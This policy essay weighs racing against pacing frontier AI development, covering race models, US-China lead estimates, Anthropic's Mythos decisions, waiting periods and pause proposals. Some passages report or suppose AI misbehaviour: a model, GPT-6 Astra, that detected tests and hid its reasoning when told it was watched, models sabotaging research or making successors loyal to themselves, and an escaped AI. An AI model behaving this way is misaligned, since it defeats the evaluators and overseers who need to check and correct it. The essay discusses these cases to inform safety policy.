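For two firms that start level at the edge of safety, pacing together is more profitable than racing together if

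monthly hazard > (1 − g) × b

where g is the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed and b is the monthly growth in each firm's profits when both race. (The hazard here is an average that summarises the danger of racing for ever.) If profits would grow by 4 percent a month and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing pays when the hazard is above 2 percent a month. Racing can still persist above that level, because a firm that holds back alone may simply fall behind.

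Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not use it to hold one another to restraint. Companies that release new models every few months can watch and respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result seems more relevant to them, provided outsiders can see what they have built internally.

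*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hurt everyone regardless of who caused it, so its size cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first. Restraint by a leading firm makes disaster less likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in this one a player who is sure that a rival will go ahead anyway has little reason to hold back.

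Gan (2026) estimates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that three companies that each choose their own pace would get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the pace that is best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. They race because each company considers only its own share of the danger it creates and hopes to win more of the market by arriving early. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

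In this scenario, a careful company that slows down does not provoke its rivals into going faster. By the same logic, a careful company that speeds up probably leads its rivals to speed up too. Gan warns that how rivals respond depends on how the market rewards the winner. He also set the reward for arriving early so that companies would choose the pace he had assumed. His model can therefore explain a race at that pace but can't predict one.

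Gan also finds that if every company open-sourced its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with equal capabilities are in the greatest danger, since each can still win by cutting corners. The results differ because, in Gan's ideal case, rivals immediately get whatever a company gains by hurrying. Real companies publish late and keep their best ideas private, so sharing could give them equal capabilities without removing the temptation to cut corners.

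### How long are the leads?

American companies are only a few months apart, so the leader can change. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Anthropic's models were consistently well behind OpenAI's until Mythos put them narrowly ahead in April 2026. Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant much. If Naam is right, anyone who hoped in 2025 that Anthropic would use its lead wisely was wrong to think it had one.

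Most estimates of the American lead over China are around six months. The first three in the table come from PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, and Sullivan's comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's comes from his November essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

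| Who made the estimate | When | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | June 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

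The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Test scores can make the gap look smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* says that Stanford University's annual report on AI found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. But Anthropic had Mythos by then and had not announced it, so a comparison of public models missed the strongest American one.

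These estimates are a rough test of whether speed widens a lead. American companies moved very fast between June 2025 and late 2026, yet their estimated lead stayed at about half a year. The lead might have shrunk if they had moved more slowly, and the estimates in the table do not all measure the same thing. Half a year also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to, about eight points on Epoch's index at the latest rate compared with four or five in 2023 and 2024. But a company that wants to stop and do safety research needs months, and moving fast does not seem to have added months to the lead.

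Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit what a developer can achieve by being ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, who studies that competition, made the more limited claim that it was probably the best open-weight model. By October, Anthropic thought that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after it released one to the public. A careful developer in the lead therefore has to worry about everyone who can run a downloaded model, as well as the company in second place.

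### Did Anthropic spend its lead?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best recent test of whether a leader will use its lead for safety. Anthropic had its first models of this class ready in February 2026. It announced Mythos on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, who used it to defend their software. It made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

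That is evidence for the argument. A company kept a valuable product from most customers for four months, and its partners got a head start on fixing flaws that other developers' models would soon be able to exploit. But safety may not have been the only motive. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of compute, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* quotes a Chinese commentator pointing out that Anthropic's service suffered a large outage on the day of the announcement. Secrecy was also hard to maintain. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos the same day.

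Keeping the model from the public also limited Anthropic's sales more than it slowed its research. Its capability research continued, and its researchers could use the model to develop the next one. The careful leader in the original argument, by contrast, stops advancing when danger is near. Holding back a release gives outsiders time to prepare for the model, but it doesn't give alignment researchers extra time before its successor.

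In February 2026, the month it finished its first Mythos-class models, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, it had pledged to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

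The new rule follows from the argument for staying ahead, because pausing in second place would let someone else set the pace. It also shows that the argument may achieve little in practice. If the leading companies are a few months apart, each can say that its lead is too small to risk by pausing. It would then keep going with inadequate safeguards, and this would happen more often in a closer race. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so it has not treated every short lead as a reason to keep going.

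### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic also wants to stay near the front so that it can influence its competitors. Under a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", the company wants to show that careful development is possible and make its competitors copy it. Amodei insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and risk reports that the public can compare with those companies' behaviour.

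Recruitment also puts pressure on other companies. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This strategy does not depend on a final pause. If it works, careless companies become more careful, and it matters less who arrives first. But Amodei admits that a leading company, while better able to make the others more careful, also speeds up the whole field. In October he said the strategy works only at the frontier. By late November he had qualified this in a footnote, writing that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

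Mowshowitz thinks that admission undermines the case for racing. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a second race, on safety, and that it encourages others to join both. He believes even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low for superintelligence, so getting everyone to match them would do little to make up for getting everyone to hurry. A company could set the same example from second place, or while tied for first, and speed up the race less. He likes the recruitment method but suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

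People also disagree about whether Anthropic is careful enough for its lead to be good news. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of complaints against the company. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), they include its huge orders for compute, its use of Claude to lead a quarter of its own research, and its changes to its safety commitments. Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done these things, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof that OpenAI cared more about profit than about humanity. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including the decision to hold back Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still do things that it would condemn in them.

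### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Some people who make this argument fear that a careless Chinese company would lose control of its AI, while others fear what the Chinese government would do with AI it controlled. Only the first fear is about catastrophe in the sense used here. The second can justify speed even if speed makes loss of control more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

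Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States faces a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it races and 20 percent if it slows down and stays ahead. If it slows down and China overtakes it, the chance is 50 percent. With a probability q that China overtakes, the risk from slowing down is

20 + 30q percent

which is below 30 percent as long as q is less than one third. If China would be exactly as careful as a racing United States, the 50 becomes 30 and slowing down is safer for any q below 1. The China argument therefore needs both a good chance of being overtaken and a rival that is clearly more reckless.

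China is not obviously more reckless than the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that Chinese standards officials want AI development monitored because AI may escape human control. Official statements don't show how companies behave, but American companies have also had serious failures, including the attack on Hugging Face.

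Trump said repeatedly in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If that were true, it would be a reason to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who can each race or accept a moratorium, and assumes that a winner who races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A frontrunner who is almost certain to win anyway gains almost nothing from racing and takes on that 15 percent risk. The temptation to race is greater when the lead is small or uncertain.

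Chinese state media treated the call for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* described the support from Amodei, Altman and Musk as a response to Chinese competition, and compared the proposed coordination to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said China and the United States should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone.

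Some Chinese researchers also feel trapped in the race. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within about a year, but says other companies would build it even if he slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that is an enmity close to 1, the level at which the leader needs the largest lead to be safe. Liu may not be typical of Chinese researchers, but readers overwhelmingly supported him. An American effort to stay ahead may therefore make rivals less willing to hold back if it is presented as a contest with an enemy.

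### Protecting a lead without speed

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead in research matters less than its lead in compute, which is about nine to one. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and he thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This estimate is close to Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles speed. The United States could then give up some of its lead for safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips.

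For instance, suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each puts half a unit into research, China has half a unit left for other uses and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The United States could use that compute to run AI systems in the economy, defend against cyberattacks or support safety research. Parrack adds that a steady pace might cause little delay overall, because accidents and forced pauses had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026.

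His argument depends on America keeping its advantage in chips. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, although the Trump administration relaxed some of these rules in 2025 and 2026, and smugglers have got around others. Mowshowitz supports three bills that Amodei recommends to tighten the controls. China could also pool its compute in one national project while American companies kept competing with one another. Each American company would then be competing against China's entire supply of compute.

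Security may matter even more than chips. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copy research secrets, or train its own models on American models' answers. Leading companies are not on course to stop a determined government from doing this. If a rival can copy each new model soon after its developer finishes it, faster progress also helps the rival. Slowing down to improve security would then protect the lead better than another advance.

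All this could keep the United States ahead for some time, but perhaps not for long enough. Lifland and his colleagues think that many years of slower progress are needed to make the danger very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. They accept that the lead matters, but they would use it to slow down. They would pause research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China during the pause. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

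## Would slowing down give alignment and government useful time?

The main objection to faster AI progress is that it leaves less time to make AI safe. Researchers need time to find out how models go wrong and how to fix them, developers to test each model before they rely on it, and governments to write laws and hire people to enforce them. Anyone who argues that faster progress is safer has to show that its advantages outweigh this lost time.

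Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to hold back AI development. He treats it as one of three factors in building advanced AI safely, along with progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risk. Restraint gives people time to work on safety and evaluate risks, so its value depends on how they use that time.

### What the time is for

Some safety research is hard to speed up. Researchers can't learn whether a safety method survives a long training run until the run is finished, or whether an agent starts to misbehave after a week of work until it has worked for a week. More researchers, human or artificial, can run more of these experiments at once, but they can't make each one much shorter.

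Testing takes time too, and the tests are getting less reliable. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When testers told the model that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote out much less of its reasoning. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another month of the same tests would probably not have shown whether it was safe, because the model could recognise them. The testers needed time to invent better tests, and nobody knows how long that takes.

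Anthropic said that delaying its next pretraining run by a few weeks helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The figure doesn't show how many of the issues were serious. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the company gave up very little progress.

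In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. He would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for further advances.

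Christiano also gives a reason to slow down before building a very powerful model rather than after. If a company finishes such a model and delays deployment, spies have time to steal it or the techniques behind it. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and pause just before deployment, because the pause would come when there is the most to steal.

### Laws and doubling times

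Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours they take a skilled person. According to estimates published in 2026, this length doubles every three to four months. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

Laws take much longer. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months later. If task length doubles every four months, AI agents will by then be able to do tasks about 23 times as long as they could when the legislature voted. The European Union planned to apply its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026, but has postponed most of them to December 2027. At that rate, task length would grow sixteenfold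 during the 16-month delay.

If slower progress increased the doubling time to eight months, task length would grow about fivefold during New York's 18 months and fourfold during the European postponement. Governments would then be writing rules for models fairly similar to the ones the rules eventually cover.

Longer tasks are only a rough guide to danger, though. Some laws also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report serious incidents still makes sense when models improve, while a rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute may soon cover the wrong models. Governments can also waste extra time. The European Union postponed its rules partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready, and slower AI progress might have reduced the pressure to finish those standards.

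Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that companies should work together on voluntary standards while governments prepare laws.

### Amodei's call for pacing

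In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

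By pacing, he means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. Training would continue, and he expects that progress would still seem fast. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work alongside their staff in a similar way.
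2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and their companies continue to invest heavily in more capable systems.

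In his November essay, Amodei turned the proposal into five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would monitor the companies. A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

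### What they have and have not retracted

Amodei still opposes a pause, and he still thinks that one in 2023 would have made little sense. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. He used to hope that careful companies could reduce the danger mainly by investing in safety, but he now thinks they also have to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

He has also become more willing to act alone. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. The waiting period and the delay it announced in November did not depend on what rivals did.

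Altman has had less to retract. His 2023 essay already expected developers to coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures, and he can say that one has arrived. He has not said he was wrong to prefer a short timeline, but he preferred it partly because he expected it to make takeoff slower. If AI is now speeding up its own development so much that companies need a rule to slow it down, the short timeline has not led to the slower takeoff he hoped for.

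Altman's agreement also commits him to little beyond the evaluators, since OpenAI can support pacing in general and still wait for governments to arrange it. Alberto recounts that when Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize for one.

### Waiting periods

A frontier company can use each new model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next one. A waiting period interrupts this loop. For a set number of days after training a much stronger model, the company has to keep using older models for research that raises capability. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could increase substantially.

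For example, suppose each model takes six months of research at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The table gives the number of months until each model is ready.

| Model | No waiting period | Two-month waiting period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 |

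The rule extends the time between the company's fourth and fifth models from 11 days to a month. The waiting period adds little delay while AI contributes little to research, but it considerably slows the fastest part of takeoff. It should therefore appeal to someone who wants a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project has estimated the effect in a much more detailed model. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that matches the best people at AI research and can automate it fully, and a top-expert-dominating AI as one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the median delay to each milestone.

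| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period are very uncertain and rest on two generous assumptions: that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in many small steps. The 14-day estimates depend on Anthropic following its rule throughout takeoff, although the company calls the rule an experiment.

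Anthropic's rule also lets staff use a new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. A better way to train agents to follow instructions, for example, could make them safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could check the doubtful cases, but they would have to understand the company's research well enough to dispute its decisions.

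A two-month delay is short by government standards, but a waiting period would give testers a fixed time to examine a new model before it could influence the next one. That matters if a misaligned model might sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

### Slowing down by more than a few months

Lifland would make the waiting period longer, and he also favors a cap on how much compute companies may use for AI research. He prefers the cap to Amodei's fifth principle, in which regulators block a model until its safeguards are good enough. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that people will dispute every such decision. An inspector can measure compute more easily than safety. However, a compute cap restrains safe and dangerous research equally unless it has exemptions, and deciding what to exempt would bring back the disputes about risk.

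The ideal option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to eventually regulate the danger directly by setting a maximum level of risk, such as 1 percent existential risk a month, and having outside assessors judge whether companies stay below it. The paper acknowledges that this would take more preparation and that governments might carry it out badly.

A monthly limit on risk has to become stricter as a slowdown gets longer. At 1 percent a month, the risk adds up to 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years. At 0.1 percent a month, it adds up to 11 percent over ten years. If regulators set the monthly limit without considering how long the dangerous period will last, slowing down could make a fairly safe transition very dangerous.

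### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs a delay of years, not months. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes its stages.

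| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030 to 2035 | People put AI to wider use, but the consortium holds it to the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2039 | The limit stays in place while researchers learn to train trustworthy AI and check that it is safe |
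| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit, and AI systems help to verify their successors |

In the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The United States would deliberately give up its lead. Advocates of speed usually regard losing that lead as a disaster, but in Gan's model, sharing research immediately removes much of the reason to race. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which each side would fear the destruction of its chips.

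Plan A also weakens the argument that delay would cause deaths, because AI at the level of top experts could do medical research for years before superintelligence arrives. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo says in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. By 2035 in the plan's scenario, AI and robots do about 85 percent of the work and the economy grows by about 100 percent a year.

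But Plan A is exposed to state hazard, because people would live with very capable AI for up to a decade before researchers had finished learning how to align it. Public research would also make that AI available to more people who might misuse it. The plan therefore needs monitoring good enough to keep the risk in each month very low. Without it, the argument for keeping the dangerous period short applies fully to Plan A.

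Getting China to agree may be harder still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint regime with China its linchpin. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI tells Shapira in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. He and his brother Edouard instead expect Trump and Xi to negotiate an emergency slowdown after an AI incident with a death toll. If they are right, work on verification has to begin before that incident, or both governments could be willing to stop but unable to check on each other.

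### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. They argue that developers can't learn to align superintelligence by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Lessons from weaker models help only if they still hold for a system much smarter than the people testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are so far from being able to establish this that an extra year or two would not be enough.

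In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods, since better methods let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a large data centre in violation of the agreement, they would support destroying it as a last resort. Other researchers have drafted an agreement that would slow or stop progress for decades if necessary. It would start by locating existing chips and add restrictions in stages.

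If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how hard alignment is, a modest slowdown only postpones the catastrophe unless governments use the time to arrange a halt. If alignment turns out to be easier, a halt of several decades would sacrifice much more than necessary. Experiments like Anthropic's can't settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers may make today's models behave well but doubt that the same methods will work on far smarter AI.

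### The 2023 argument that a pause would backfire

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *AI pause will likely backfire*, which the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote for an online debate that September, argued that such a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. She expected it to hold back alignment research, make a fast takeoff more likely and push AI development into secret projects or countries with looser rules.

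Belrose first argued that alignment researchers needed feedback from stronger models. She thought they had achieved little before GPT-3, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She expected a pause to send them back to speculation that no experiment could correct.

A commenter replied that this reading of history assumes that newer methods succeed. The failure of earlier, theoretical work doesn't show that they do. Training a chatbot to be polite might only teach it to play a nicer character, without changing its goals.

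Events since then partly support both of them. A pause in 2023 would have delayed the discovery that agents could work together to attack other companies, which GPT-4 was too weak to do. But the agents of 2026 behaved badly in ways that polite chatbots had not revealed. And a pause starting now would leave researchers with models they could learn far more from than GPT-4, so Belrose's argument is weaker today.

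### Objections to badly designed slowdowns

Belrose's fear of a fast takeoff depends on a pause ending suddenly. Her critics in the debate said nobody was proposing this. They wanted a pause to lead to permanent international rules that would let developers build only systems they had shown to be safe. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it. Her warning is fair, since governments often end policies for political reasons.

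A slowdown can also hinder the alignment research it is meant to help. If alignment researchers need official approval for every experiment on a strong model, the delay may slow them more than it slows capability researchers, who usually get clearer results from each experiment. Exempting safety research prevents this, although companies may then relabel other work as safety research. Anthropic's waiting period already has such an exemption.

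Hidden projects and emigrating researchers are mainly a problem for partial pauses. If two careful companies stop and three careless ones continue, researchers who dislike the pause can move to the careless companies, which also attract the customers and investors. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause. Amodei's second step partly addresses this problem by binding every frontier company in the democracies, though it leaves out China.

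Even people who favour a pause accept that it can also start at the wrong time. If it comes long before models are dangerous, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to support another when they need it. If it comes after a company has built a dangerous model, much of the harm may already be done. It works better to start the pause when a model meets a condition, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack without help, than to start it on a set date. But checking the condition requires tests, and Astra could recognise many of the tests it was given.

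Waiting periods avoid several of these problems. They have no single end date, allow safety research and start whenever a company finishes a much stronger model. But they are much too short to give alignment researchers or governments the years that Lifland thinks they need.

### Objections to any long slowdown

Any slowdown that lasts for years needs enforcement, and enforcement gets harder with time. At the start, inspectors only have to watch large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. In the 2023 debate, a commenter who opposed a pause suggested that governments record the location of every large cluster of AI chips, because an escaped superhuman AI would need one to run on. But if the compute needed to train a given model fell fourfold a year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 10 in five years, and inspectors would struggle to find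 every room with that many chips.

Governments could slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting research on them as well as large training runs. But watching researchers is more intrusive than watching data centres, and the people who enforced the rules would gain a lot of power that they might be reluctant to give up.

Belrose considered tyranny the biggest danger of a global pause. She thought governments probably couldn't establish one, but put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if they did. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. By those estimates, a global pause would make things far worse even if it removed the AI risk completely.

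The conclusion depends on the size of the AI risk. Suppose the chance of disaster without a pause is 50 percent, as Christiano thinks, and a pause cuts it to 5 percent but brings a 35 percent chance of tyranny. The chance of disaster or tyranny is then about 38 percent, so the pause is still safer. One of Belrose's critics also questioned her estimate of the risk of tyranny, arguing that a treaty with inspections from several countries gives nobody the powers of a world government, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons hasn't produced a dictatorship. Belrose replied that an AI pause would very likely need something stronger than an ordinary treaty.

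Enforcement could also lead to war. A country that halted its own development might be tempted to attack a rival's data centres before the rival became too powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept some risk of war because they consider superintelligence worse. A slowdown within one country is much less likely to cause war, but a rival can overtake that country if the slowdown lasts too long.

### Would investors ever come back?

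An objection from late 2026 is that a pause would permanently end investment in AI. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models. If governments stopped the development of those models once, investors might never again expect to earn their money back.

The concern that a pause would end investment for good is hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang. Without that investment, companies would have much less new compute to use after the pause, so the jump in capability would be smaller.

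A pause would also leave companies with plenty to sell. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building stronger models tomorrow while people kept using existing ones, which she thinks could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor similarly expects current models to support years of innovation and growth, which would require more data centres.

Even if the objection is right, it mostly concerns AI's benefits, not its safety. A collapse in investment would delay medicines and make shareholders poorer, but it would also keep AI progress slow for longer. It would raise the risk only indirectly, for instance if companies cut safety research to save money.

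### Has anyone ever stopped a technology like this?

Sceptics also doubt that countries would agree to a long slowdown. One participant in the 2023 debate claimed that in the last 150 years, nobody had effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, immediately useful, and profitable or militarily valuable. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could find a counterexample. His opponent named human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, which industry used widely before an international agreement phased them out.

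Grace had already given a longer list in her 2022 essay. She argued that people quite often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and many kinds of medical research, and that scientists themselves arranged a moratorium on early genetic engineering. In most of these cases, ordinary rules, public disapproval and researchers' own caution were enough without a world government.

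Her examples are good evidence that societies can slow a technology down, but weaker evidence that they can halt one worldwide. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and no government thought it would lose a war without human cloning. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military value, and treaties limited their spread but left several countries with large arsenals.

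Because of this uncertainty, some people want governments to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes Anthropic's endorsement and names Amodei among the signatories.

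In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing in this way, though they warn that slowing AI has serious downsides. They recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Better ways to verify what a data centre is doing would be one example, because they would help enforce a waiting period, an agreement with China or a complete halt. They take years to develop, and faster AI progress leaves less time for that work.
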